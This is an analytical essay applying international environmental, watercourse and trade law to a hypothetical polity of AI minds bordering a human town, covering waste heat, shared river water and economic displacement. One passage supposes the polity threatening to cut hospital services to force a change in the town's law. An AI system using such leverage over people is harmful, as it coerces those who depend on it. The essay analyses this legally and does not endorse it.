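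Inspectors could check a heat limit more easily than a sulphur limit. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so meters on the supply lines would show how much heat the polity was producing, and a thermometer in the pond would show how much it was storing. If the polity had its own generators, it would have to let inspectors read the meters on those too. Temperature readings in the town would be less useful on their own, because the town's streets, cars and air conditioners warm the same air. At Trail, by contrast, the gas in the valley had only one large source by the 1930s.

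A 1978 European directive, since repealed, barred heated discharges from warming designated salmon waters by more than 1.5°C. Under that limit, the polity could discharge about 250 megawatts into the shared river, a fortieth of its waste heat.

### The planetary total

One watt per square metre over the whole Earth is about 510 terawatts, the heat output of 51,000 polities at 10 gigawatts each. A single 10-gigawatt polity would reach that total after about 15.6 doublings. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates that the heat from all human energy use today averages 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added.

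Balbi and Lingam derive the resulting temperature from the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates. For small amounts of heat their formula reduces to

Δ*T* / *T*₀ ≈ *Q* / ((1 − *A*) *S*)

where *T*₀ is the surface temperature without the extra heat (288 kelvin), *Q* the waste heat per square metre, *A* the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3) and *S* the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre). One watt per square metre gives about 0.3°C. The formula assumes that the atmosphere doesn't change, and since warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, the true figure would probably be two or three times as large.

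The time this takes depends almost entirely on the growth rate. At 3 per cent a year, 15.6 doublings take about 360 years. At 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of AI's power demand, they take about 72 years. A digital population that doubled every year would need less than 16 years, if it could build power stations fast enough. Balbi and Lingam conclude that even 1 per cent growth, if it never stopped, would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

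At this scale, the source of the energy matters. Burning gas, splitting uranium or fusing hydrogen releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, but sunlight mostly warms the planet whether or not anyone uses it first. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe.

Balbi and Lingam are more careful about solar panels, which are usually darker than the ground beneath them and absorb light that the ground would have reflected into space. For a perfectly black panel that turned all its light into electricity, the added heat would be 30 per cent of the power produced. Real panels convert only about a fifth of the light. A panel that reflects 10 per cent, on pale ground that reflected 30 per cent, absorbs an extra fifth of the sunlight, so the heat it adds roughly equals the electricity it supplies. Over dark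 ground, such as forest, it adds almost no heat. Solar power therefore avoids most of the planetary problem only if the panels are built on fairly dark ground.

Solar power does little to protect the town from waste heat. Even in a sunny place, the polity would need about 250 square kilometres of panels, two and a half times its territory. It would have to import most of its electricity, which would turn into heat where it was used.

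### Whether AI's heat is already a planetary limit

Zhu and Zhu's second paper proposes adding AI's heat as a tenth "planetary boundary" to a well-known list of nine environmental limits that humanity should stay within. It also calculates that, at the current rate of heating, the Earth will reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels in 6.5 years. The Earth can warm by another 0.3°C before then, and each degree takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, which leaves room for 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth now absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.

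The division is correct, but AI's heat has almost no effect on the 6.5-year figure. The imbalance of 1.36 watts per square metre comes mainly from greenhouse gases, and Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". The heat from all human energy use is about 3 per cent of the imbalance. In Zhu and Zhu's worst scenario, AI's heat cuts the 6.5 years to four or five. That would require AI to release an average of 200 to 430 terawatts over the period, ten to twenty times humanity's current total energy use.

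Their equation also adds up AI's heat year after year as though none of it escaped. A steady source of heat warms the planet only until the surface is warm enough to radiate the extra energy away. But much of the carbon dioxide emitted stays in the air, so steady emissions keep increasing the warming. If the polity ran on gas, its direct heat would add about 40 millionths of a watt per square metre and stay at that level. Its carbon dioxide would add roughly another 25 millionths every year and overtake the heat within two years, so a government worried about the climate should first ask what fuel the polity uses.

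In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) define a "Kelvin limit" at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They calculate that the world would reach it in 67 years at 15 per cent annual growth, but they apply AI's growth rate to all human energy use, 633 exajoules a year. By their figures, AI used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, which is about 50 gigawatts. At the same growth rate, AI's energy use alone would take about 107 years to reach the limit.

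Nachtrieb and Smith could fairly reply that forty years is a small correction, since their main point is that steady exponential growth outweighs any starting figure. But their argument depends entirely on growth staying steady, which would mean AI's power use multiplying about nine million times. They list reasons why growth might slow much earlier, including energy prices and more efficient hardware. Waste heat is not a planetary limit now, but it could become one for a civilisation that runs on fusion and keeps doubling its energy use.

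### A cap on the global total

By Balbi and Lingam's formula, 10 gigawatts would warm the planet by about six millionths of a degree. The small size of that effect would not by itself exempt the polity from the no-harm principle, which also covers small contributions to a combined risk, as the International Court of Justice held for greenhouse gases. But by the same formula, all of humanity's waste heat warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree, so no state could yet show significant harm from it. The duty to look ahead would still apply, and a polity that planned to double every year ought to assess how much warming that growth would cause.

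The smelter's regime would do little to limit the total heat released worldwide. It worked by moving emissions to hours when the air could carry them away, but a joule adds the same amount to the global total whatever the weather. The regime also controlled only a single plant. If one polity cut its heat, any other state could cancel the reduction by releasing more.

A global cap would need an agreed total and a way to divide it. If states agreed on 0.1 watts per square metre, the total would be 51 terawatts, about two and a half times what humanity uses now. Dividing that by surface area would give the polity, with its 100 square kilometres, 10 megawatts, a thousandth of what it draws. Dividing it by population would reward whoever copied themselves fastest, the problem Shulman and Bostrom found with an equal basic income. Dividing it by past use would favour the human countries that industrialised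 first. The no-harm principle requires each state to take care, and the Court has said that states must also cooperate, but neither duty specifies how to divide the total.

Overshooting a heat cap would be easier to reverse than overshooting a carbon budget. If states cut their waste heat, the planet would gradually return to its earlier temperature, whereas carbon dioxide already in the air would go on warming it for centuries. States could therefore wait to impose a cap until total waste heat neared a level they had fixed in advance. But they would have to negotiate the shares early, because a polity that doubled its heat output every year would go from a tenth of the allowance to all of it in a little over three years.

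A cap might also push growth off the planet, since machines in orbit radiate most of their heat into space. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, call solar collection in space the obvious next step. In their first paper, Zhu and Zhu welcome orbital data centres as a "thermal quarantine zone", provided each one saves the Earth more heat than its launch releases, but in their second they say that launch costs and the difficulty of shedding heat in a vacuum rule them out on any useful scale.

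## Water, power and materials: sharing what both sides need

Machines that stay on the ground can keep most of their heat out of a neighbour's air by evaporating water. In the border example, that water would come from the shared river.

Taking water is a different kind of spillover from sending heat, because both sides have a right to use the river. The polity does nothing wrong merely by leaving the town with less water than before, so the law starts from each side's share.

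### Shares in a river

The main treaty on the subject is the United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), which came into force in 2014. Article 5 requires each state to use a shared river in an "equitable and reasonable manner". That doesn't mean equal shares. The International Law Commission, which drafted the text, explained in 1994 that states have equal rights to a river but that the amount each may take depends on the circumstances. Article 6 lists seven kinds of circumstance and gives none of them a fixed weight:

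- natural conditions, such as the climate and the river's flow
- each state's social and economic needs
- the population that depends on the river in each state
- the effects of one state's use on the others
- existing and potential uses
- conservation and economical use of the water, and what these cost
- whether there is an alternative of comparable value to a particular use

A polity that had not joined the treaty would have much the same duty under customary international law. The leading recent case is the International Court of Justice's *Status and Use of the Silala* (2022). The Silala rises in Bolivian wetlands and flows into Chile. In 1928 a railway company built channels on the Bolivian side, and Bolivia later argued that it owned the extra water the channels produced. Chile sued in 2016. By the end of the hearings Bolivia had accepted that the law of shared rivers covered all the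 water, so the Court found it had nothing left to decide on most of the claims.

The Court still set out the customary rule that every state on a shared river has a right to an equitable share and a duty not to deprive the others of theirs. The no-harm principle applies as well. Shares are not fixed, so a tribunal has to compare the states' actual situations and uses at a given time. By that reasoning, the town's farmers could not insist forever on the volume they have always used, and the polity could not treat extra water as its private property just because it had dredged the channel.

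The Court rejected Chile's argument that custom requires states to exchange information about any planned measure that might affect a shared river. Under custom, states must notify and consult only when there is a risk of significant harm. Members of the treaty also agree to give a neighbour six months to reply, and six more if the project is especially hard to evaluate. The neighbour can then ask for another six-month pause while the two sides negotiate, so a project could wait a year and a half.

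One state may harm another even when it takes only its fair share. The treaty's drafters imagined a dam that would bring electricity to hundreds of thousands of people in one country and destroy recreational fishing for a few hundred in the next. They thought the dam would probably be equitable despite the significant harm. The state building it would still have to design and run it carefully. If the harm happened anyway, that state would have to discuss possible adjustments and compensation.

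The final version of Article 7 changed the wording but kept this idea. A state that causes significant harm without its neighbour's agreement must take all appropriate measures to end or reduce the harm, with "due regard" for equitable use. Significant harm therefore counts heavily against a use of the river but does not automatically rule it out. The polity would find it harder to make a similar argument about heat, because no rule gives it an equitable share of the town's air.

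### Consultation without a veto

In the 1950s France wanted to dam Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees, increase its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and divert the water towards the Atlantic to generate electricity. The water would otherwise have flowed into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France first offered to return only what Spanish users needed. After Spain objected, it agreed to return an equal amount through a tunnel, then guaranteed a minimum quantity, and finally offered to time the flow to suit the irrigation season. Spain maintained that France could not divert the water from its natural course without Spanish consent.

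In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), the Arbitral Tribunal ruled for France. It based its decision on an 1866 border treaty, but it also examined customary law and found no rule that gave Spain a veto.

France did have to consult Spain in good faith. A state can violate that duty by ending talks without justification, delaying them abnormally or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals. The tribunal held that France had to consider every interest its project might affect, even one that was not a legal right, and give Spanish interests a reasonable place in the final scheme. France's successive concessions met that standard. The later *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* required the French electricity company to return as much water as it diverted.

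The tribunal remarked that Spain could have brought a claim if the returned water had been polluted or at a harmful temperature, but Spain had alleged neither. So even if the polity returned all the river water it used to cool its machines, the town could still complain that the water was too warm.

Spain also feared that the works would let France cut off the flow at will. The tribunal answered that nobody may presume bad faith. It found no rule against a state gaining the physical power to injure its neighbour, as long as the state's promises bar it from using that power. A town downstream of a much more capable digital polity might find this answer unsettling, and would do well to negotiate joint control of the sluices.

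A state that goes ahead alone with a joint river project must still leave its neighbour a fair share of the water. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, and Hungary later abandoned its part. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its own territory and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the water through a canal to its power station. In its 1997 Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the treaty but had not lost its right to an equitable share of the river. The court also held that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure, because it was disproportionate. So if the town's country cut off electricity it had promised, the polity could not respond by taking most of the river.

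The Court distinguished preparing to divert the river from diverting it. Czechoslovakia was entitled to build works it could still abandon, and its breach began only when it dammed the Danube. The polity could likewise build its intake pipes without yet taking more than its share, though it might have to notify the town's government first.

### Choosing between the river and the air

According to NatureFinance (2025), data centres in the United States consumed 66 billion litres of water in 2023, or about 2 cubic metres a second, with 84 per cent of it consumed at very large "hyperscale" sites. If the polity removed all its heat by evaporation, it would consume about 4 cubic metres a second, almost twice as much. Ordinary data centres need less water for their size because many cool partly or wholly with air.

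The polity's electricity use would be less extreme, at 10 gigawatts. That is a fifth of the 50 gigawatts that Nachtrieb and Smith's figures imply for AI in 2024, though 50 gigawatts is closer to the usual estimate for all data centres.

Much smaller sites have already caused disputes over water. NatureFinance reports that Dutch farmers opposed a large data centre planned by Meta, and that a court in Santiago, Chile, told Google to revise its data centre application and rethink the cooling because of a long drought.

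The 4 cubic metres of water a second that the polity uses for cooling would supply the homes of about 2.3 million people at 150 litres each a day. Those homes would return most of the water to the river after treatment, but evaporated water may fall as rain in another valley. At the river's normal flow, losing a tenth might do little harm. If a dry summer reduced the flow to 10 cubic metres a second, the same cooling would take two-fifths of it.

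The town's government could then argue that the polity had an alternative. According to the International Law Commission, an alternative can meet the same need without using water, if it is broadly comparable in feasibility, practicability and cost. Cooling with fans and dry radiators seems to qualify, although it costs more and works badly in hot weather. But by the rough estimate given earlier, it could warm the town by about 4°C on a clear night with little wind.

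On the same kind of night, evaporation would also add about 2 grams of water to each cubic metre of air, which at 20°C raises the relative humidity by about 12 percentage points. The town might get more fog, and hot nights would be harder to bear.

The polity could also combine the two methods. For example, it could cool with air for most of the year and evaporate water only on 100 clear, still nights, for eight hours each, using just enough water to keep the town's warming to 1°C.

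| Cooling method | Warming on a clear night | Water use on a clear night | Average water use over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air only | 4.1°C | None | None |
| Evaporation only | Close to zero | 4.1 m³/s | 4.1 m³/s |
| Air, plus evaporation on 100 nights | 1°C | 3.1 m³/s | 0.3 m³/s |

The combined method would take less than 1 per cent of the river's normal flow over the year. The still nights might well come in summer, when the river was low, but a pond of about 90,000 cubic metres would hold enough for one night. Refilling it steadily over 24 hours would take about 1 cubic metre a second.

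The polity would have to pay for two cooling systems, and the cost is a relevant factor under Article 6. Even so, a polity could easily exceed its equitable share of water in a dry summer if it used only evaporative cooling, and would struggle to show due diligence over the heat if it used only air cooling. The rules on rivers and on the air developed separately, and neither set includes a way to weigh one kind of harm against the other. The Lake Lanoux tribunal's requirement to consider every affected interest suggests that the two governments should discuss both harms together.

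The humans might disagree among themselves. Farmers downstream would want dry cooling, and the townspeople would want evaporative cooling. Since the polity owes its duties to their country, the national government would decide which complaint to press.

Any agreement would also have to allow for growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, tentatively estimates that once robots can build more robots without human help, their number could at first double in about a year. If the polity's water use doubled every year, it would rise from a tenth of the river to four-fifths in three years, which is about the share Czechoslovakia took from the Danube. A fixed allocation would work badly for a polity growing that fast, so the agreement would need a limit on growth or frequent reviews.

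### Vital human needs

Under Article 10 of the United Nations Convention, no use of a river has automatic priority, but when uses conflict, states must give "special regard" to "vital human needs". Cinelli (2013) considers this the closest the treaty comes to mentioning a human right to water. According to IELRC, a research centre on environmental law, the negotiating states recorded their agreement that the phrase means paying special attention to providing enough water to sustain human life, including drinking water and water for growing food to prevent starvation.

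In a severe drought, the town's drinking water would come first. The digital polity might argue that its inhabitants need cooling water just as badly.

On a narrow reading, "human" means human beings. The negotiators had thirst and famine in mind, and even a generous reading does not cover an AI that was never human. Machines also rarely need water the way bodies do. They can cool with air, run more slowly, or stop and restart later from storage, but a person without water for a week will probably die.

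A broad reading starts from the rule's purpose of keeping people alive. If a faithful emulation of a human brain is conscious, as Bostrom and Shulman hold, it may seem arbitrary to protect the original person and not the emulation. The human body also uses water for cooling, through sweat, and that water counts as part of a person's vital needs. Water for crops counts too, although no one drinks it, so water can be vital without entering a body. An emulation that is shut down may never be restarted if the drought doesn't end or the operators lose the stored copies.

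The narrow reading fits the treaty's words better, and a court would probably adopt it for AI systems. Emulated humans would have a stronger case against it.

The choice between the readings affects only a small share of the polity's cooling water, because the priority covers just what people need to survive. If the polity's minds ran a hundred times faster than human brains, they could slow to human speed during a drought. If their power use fell in proportion, the whole polity would need about 100 megawatts. Removing that much heat by evaporation would take about 40 litres of water a second, a thousandth of the river's normal flow. Even on the broad reading, the polity would have no special claim to the other 99 per cent of its cooling water. On the narrow reading, its inhabitants' survival could still count among the social needs listed in Article 6.

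The broad reading also gives a polity an incentive to copy its inhabitants, because each new mind would have vital needs of its own and would add to the polity's claim on a shrinking river. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing in advance how many minds the priority covers.

### Buying power, land and minerals

The law of shared rivers applies because one side can use up water before it reaches the other, without the other's consent. The polity could not escape this law by drilling wells, since the treaty defines a watercourse to include groundwater that forms a single system with the river. An oil or gas field beneath the border raises a similar problem, because pumping on one side can drain the other.

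Most of what the polity needs is not shared in this sense. If it buys copper from a mine in a third country, the owner has chosen to sell, and the town's country never had a right to that copper. The purchase leaves as little copper for others as a seizure would, and the town may have to pay more, but a higher price is an economic effect. The same goes for land, and for electricity from a power station that could have sold to either side. The town's government could restrict sales from its own territory, subject to any trade agreements, but it could not use watercourse law to demand an equitable share of the world's copper.

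A purchase can still have physical effects that the law covers. If the polity's electricity comes from a dam on the shared river, watercourse law applies to the dam, whatever the terms of the sale. If a copper mine poisons a river that crosses a border, the no-harm principle applies to the state where the mine is. The polity, as the customer, would normally have no obligation under it.

Some domestic laws go further and hold companies accountable for their suppliers' conduct. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) assesses whether these laws can regulate AI companies, since producing the materials for AI can involve human rights violations and environmental harm. *Sustainable AI and the Imperative of Global Distributive Justice* (Neves, 2026) explores regulation that reaches beyond a country's borders, with responsibility shared among states, companies, international organisations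 and civil society. Such rules might indirectly cover a digital polity that bought its minerals through companies, but human legislators would have less power over one that bought them as a state.

### The study of 247 data-centre projects

*Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers via Transboundary Harm*, a 2025 study of 247 AI data-centre projects, argues that international liability already covers some of these effects. It finds that countries with more carbon-intensive electricity were more likely to attract new projects, and that moderate water shortages deterred investors only where there was no "carbon advantage". It estimates that the projects moved 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and 1.78 billion litres of water use to other countries in their first year, and argues that these amounts are large enough to count as "appreciable harm" under the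 customary duty. It attributes 71 per cent of the effects to companies it considers covered by the European Union's corporate due diligence directive.

The figures need checking before anyone relies on them in court. The abstract gives a median difference between locations of 348 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, but even a coal plant emits only about one kilogram per kilowatt-hour. The abstract probably should have said megawatt-hour. With that correction, the carbon total would correspond to about 61 terawatt-hours of electricity, while the water total, at the study's median of 0.49 litres per kilowatt-hour, would correspond to only 3.6 terawatt-hours. This seventeenfold gap needs explaining, even though medians need not reproduce totals exactly.

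The legal argument is also much stronger for carbon than for water. The 2025 climate opinion confirmed that the no-harm principle covers greenhouse gases. The water total averages about 56 litres a second, spread over many places. That much could ruin a small stream but make no difference to a large river, so the total alone cannot show significant harm. The no-harm principle also requires harm to another state. When a foreign company uses water from a river entirely within the host country, the shortage stays in that country, so the principle does not apply.

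The case for regulating the companies does not depend on that principle. A directive on corporate due diligence can require a company to look for and address damage in its operations abroad, even if no water or pollution crosses a border. The study found that only 7 per cent of the companies reported their water use, so disclosure would be a sensible first requirement.

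## Economic pressure and the line between harm and competition

A digital polity could do the town more damage by trading with it than by taking its water. It could sell professional work for less than a person needs to live on, and outbid people for land and energy. The law of transboundary harm covers neither practice, however poor the town becomes.

### Why the Commission left out economic loss

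According to Xue (2003), in *Transboundary Damage in International Law*, one of the International Law Commission's major early debates was whether to cover only environmental damage or every kind of harm, including harm from trade and finance. An early outline in the United Nations' *1735th Meeting* (1982), a record of the Commission's discussions, covered any "loss or injury to persons or things" in another state. A note to the outline left losses without a physical origin for later.

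*International liability for injurious consequences* (Mohamed-Ahmed, 1987) describes how Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first Special Rapporteur on the subject, settled that question by limiting his draft to physical activities with physical consequences across a border. He did so after objections from governments and other members of the Commission. The 2001 articles kept that limit.

The International Law Commission excluded harm from state policies in "monetary, socio-economic or similar fields" in order to keep the topic "within a manageable scope". Almost any economic policy hurts someone abroad. A rise in interest rates can bankrupt foreign borrowers, and if central banks had to notify and consult everyone at risk, they could hardly set rates at all.

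Economic harm can be serious even though it is excluded. Xue accepts that seizures of foreign property, discriminatory trade practices and currency policies can all do grave damage across a border, and reports that the Commission thought different rules should deal with them.

Many financial losses qualify under the 2001 articles, depending on how they come about. Suppose the polity adds $300 a year to a household's electricity bill. If it does this by warming the air, so that the household runs its air conditioner for longer, the loss has a physical cause and the no-harm principle could cover it. If it does this by buying so much power that the price rises, the household loses the same amount but has no claim. Even a physical cause may not be enough, since the Trail Smelter tribunal refused to compensate shops whose customers had lost income because of the fumes.

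### The economist's version of the line

Economists draw a similar line for a different reason. A *technological* externality changes what somebody can produce or enjoy, as when fumes kill a crop. With a *pecuniary* externality, the crop grows as before but sells for less. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, a column that traces the distinction to the economist Jacob Viner, points out that an effect on outsiders is necessary but not sufficient for a market failure.

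The usual case for ignoring pecuniary externalities goes roughly like this:

1. When a price changes, whatever one side of each sale loses, the other side gains.
2. Where the change leads people to make or buy different things, the gains exceed the losses, because resources move to whoever will pay most for them.
3. The winners could therefore compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead.
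4. If the losers ought to have compensation, a government can pay them out of taxes without stopping the trade.
5. So a price change is no reason to restrict an activity or to hold anyone liable for it.

The first step of the argument requires that someone gain what another person loses. Cheaper accounting meets this condition, but fumes don't, because nobody gains the crop that the farmer loses. The argument also explains why few people want a law that would have let candle-makers sue the inventor of the light bulb.

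The Commission's articles exclude more than price effects. A government that seizes a foreign-owned factory does no physical damage, so the articles don't cover the seizure, even though it is more than a change in price. The case for ignoring price effects therefore can't justify everything the Commission excluded.

### When wages no longer buy the basics

Suppose the town has 10,000 workers, each supporting a household and working 2,000 hours a year. Competition from the polity cuts their wage from $30 an hour to $8. Machine labour also makes many goods cheaper. Then the polity grows, and its demand doubles the price of everything that depends mainly on land and energy.

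| Per household, per year | Before | After cheap digital labour | After land and energy also double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $60,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Rent, food and heating | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Other basic goods | $8,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Left over | $40,000 | $3,000 | −$9,000 |

The fall in wages alone would leave the households poor but able to live, but combined with higher land and energy prices, it puts them below subsistence.

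The first premise still holds fairly well here. The workers lose $440 million a year in wages, and the people who buy their labour save the same amount. The workers' households also pay an extra $120 million for land and energy, which goes to landowners and energy suppliers. The workers get $70 million back through cheaper goods, so other people end up $490 million better off.

The second premise is weaker than it looks because it measures value by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. A family that will starve without a field can still lose it to a richer bidder. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries might get more well-being from the land than the family would, but we can't tell from the price whether they do. The premise also assumes fairly complete markets, but an accountant could not have bought insurance against the arrival of a digital polity.

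The third premise is arithmetically correct. The households need another $90 million to afford the basics, and a tax of less than a fifth of the $490 million would cover that.

The argument depends on the fourth premise. If the winners live in the town's country, its government can tax them, and if the workers own the land, the higher rents come back to them. But if the buyers are foreign firms and the landowner is the polity, the town's government cannot tax either of them, and the town's residents have no vote in the polity and no shares in anything that is growing. The winners could still compensate the residents, but nobody can force them to. Timing also matters, because late compensation cannot help people who have already starved.

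Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, puts the problem in a general form. His model treats humans and machines alike, as "entities" that supply labour and use up resources to maintain themselves or multiply:

*Y* = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*), with *X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *Y*

Here *Y* is total output, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are human and machine labour, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities. *T* is something nobody can make more of, such as land. *X*ₕ and *X*ₘ are what humans and machines use up, and together they use everything. More machines increase output but also compete with humans for *T*. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, describes how superintelligent entities could command a growing share of scarce resources while most humans fall below subsistence.

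### Whether trade would still leave enough to share

Even if the humans can always trade, comparative advantage does not guarantee them a wage they can live on, as Korinek argues in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*. The principle is that two parties can both gain from exchange even if one of them is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work where it compares best with the other. The workers in the last column of the table still gain something from each sale, but they earn $9,000 a year less than they need to live on.

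A better reply is that a rich enough economy could support humans with a very small share of its output. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, report Shulman's estimate that 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth would supply about a million watts per person. People now use a few thousand watts each, well under 1 per cent of that. With such an energy supply, the polity could meet the human population's physical needs out of a few months' growth.

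This reply seems right about what is possible. It supports an agreement to share the gains but gives no reason to expect one. In the Darden article, Korinek also accepts that technological progress could in principle make everybody better off. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) recommends wealth taxes, a universal basic income and caps on resource use. A cap would directly address the rise in land and energy prices, and the polity could agree to one in a treaty. The taxes and the basic income need a government with authority over those who gain.

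### How likely displacement is

O'Neill and colleagues describe a split between economists and AI researchers over how AI will affect jobs. Many economists expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with new jobs replacing the old ones. Many AI researchers expect mass unemployment once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can, is combined with robots. The two groups' forecasts of economic growth differ as widely, largely because the AI researchers expect AGI and most of the economists do not, according to O'Neill and colleagues.

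If that is the source of the disagreement, the economists' reassurance has little bearing on the border example, where the polity already consists of minds that can do the work. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk by Korinek, explains why past experience may be a poor guide. During the industrial age, labour stayed scarce as machines multiplied, and living standards in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. Labour is no longer scarce in a society that can add a worker by building another server.

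Human wages could keep rising indefinitely if there are always harder tasks that only people can do and investment keeps pace with automation. If machines can eventually do every task, wages fall. They could also fall earlier, while there are still tasks only people can do, if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates jobs for them.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year without any new technology beyond AGI. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The estimate assumes AI that can do human cognitive work, and in August 2026 Binder thought existing systems were not close to that.

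Binder also expects that, at first, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might work in factories. Resources could therefore become scarce while wages were still good. If a government waited for unemployment before acting, the polity might already have bought the land.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from income to power. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI gradually replaces people in those roles, these institutions have less reason to serve them, and losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. The paper argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe even without a sudden advance in AI or an AI hostile to humans.

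Binder makes a related comparison with oil states, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't always have this effect, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Binder agrees that the outcome isn't inevitable and calls the main constraints political.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair objection to treating them as forecasts. It weakens the claim about incentives less, because progress could stall after a government had already stopped needing most of its taxpayers.

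With a border, the town's government would still answer to human voters, which is much of the attraction of separate jurisdictions. But as wages fell, it would collect less tax from those voters and might come to rely on payments from the polity, such as rent for land, in which case it would start to resemble Binder's oil state. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, and concludes that much of the remedy would have to come late in the process, by managing AI's place in society and meeting people's needs. The town's government would have to do this while its own revenue was disappearing.

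### Pressure with a demand attached

International law restricts economic pressure when a state uses it to force another state's decisions. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had armed and trained rebels against Nicaragua's government. It had also ended economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in 1985, banned all trade with the country.

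The Court held that a state may not use coercion over matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It found that American support for the rebels broke this rule of non-intervention but that the economic measures did not, though it barely explained why they didn't. It also said that no state has to go on trading with another unless it has promised to. The United States had made such a promise in a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, and the trade ban broke that treaty.

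Suppose the town's hospitals have come to depend on the polity's services, and the polity threatens to withdraw them unless the town's country drops its limit on waste heat. The country would have some basis for a complaint, because the polity is trying to dictate its law. The 1986 judgment suggests that the complaint would probably fail without a supply treaty. Lawyers still disagree about whether economic pressure could count as coercion if it were severe enough, and a threat to services that hospitals need would be a stronger case than a cut to a sugar quota.

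If the polity undercuts the town's workers but makes no demands, the rule doesn't apply. The workers may be ruined, but the polity isn't trying to change their government's decisions.

The European Union's anti-coercion instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, sets a lower threshold for pressure but also requires a demand. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the Union or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, the same month Lithuanian goods stopped clearing Chinese customs after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name.

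The European Commission normally has four months to investigate. The member states then decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists, and the Union must try negotiation before it responds. Its possible responses include tariffs and limits on services, investment and public contracts. A town in the Union would have a good case if the polity threatened its hospitals over the heat limit, but no case if the polity only sold cheap accounting.

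### Trade remedies

Trade law comes closest to treating competition itself as an injury. The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) let a member raise tariffs above the level it has promised, provided it can pass one of these tests:

| Remedy | What the importing country must show about the imports | Injury to its own industry | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | They have surged, fairly or not | Serious | Four years, extendable to eight |
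| Anti-dumping duty | They sell for less than at home, or for less than cost plus a reasonable profit | Material | The price gap; five years unless renewed |
| Countervailing duty | A government subsidises particular firms or industries that make them | Material | The subsidy; five years unless renewed |

"Serious" is the stricter standard. For all of these remedies, the authorities must also show that the imports caused the injury, without attributing to them damage from other causes. If the town's own firms had replaced half their staff with AI, the investigators would have to separate the effect of those job losses from the effect of the polity's imports.

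The polity could come under these rules without being a state, because the WTO also admits separate customs territories that control their own trade, such as Hong Kong and Taiwan.

An *anti-dumping duty* would usually not apply. The polity's labour may be cheap because it costs little to supply, and there is no dumping if the polity charges its own citizens the same low price. A *countervailing duty* would apply if the polity's government gave its exporters free electricity, but not if everyone in the polity got the same benefit.

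A safeguard fits much better because it does not require unfair conduct. But safeguards exist to give an industry time to adjust, and eight years of protection will not help people whose competitors keep getting better at any work those people might retrain for.

A larger gap is that all these remedies apply only to goods, while accounting, design and legal drafting are services. WTO members agreed in the 1990s to negotiate a safeguard for services but have never concluded one, and no WTO agreement provides for anti-dumping duties on services. If the polity exported robots instead, the rules would apply, but the town's robot-makers would have to prove injury, because the workers whom the robots replaced do not make a competing product.

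The town's country could still restrict digital services if it had never promised to admit them. In the example, a complete ban would keep earnings at $60,000. Basics would cost $32,000 after land and energy prices doubled, and households could afford them until those prices reached about 4.3 times their original level. The country would also give up cheap medicine, engineering and research. Binder doubts that bans would last, since production would move to a neighbour that allowed it, making that country rich.

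To address higher prices for land and energy, the town's country would need to control what it sells rather than what it buys. It could restrict foreign ownership of land, as far as any investment treaties allow. WTO rules generally forbid export bans, except for critical shortages, but mostly allow export taxes if they apply equally to exports to all other members.

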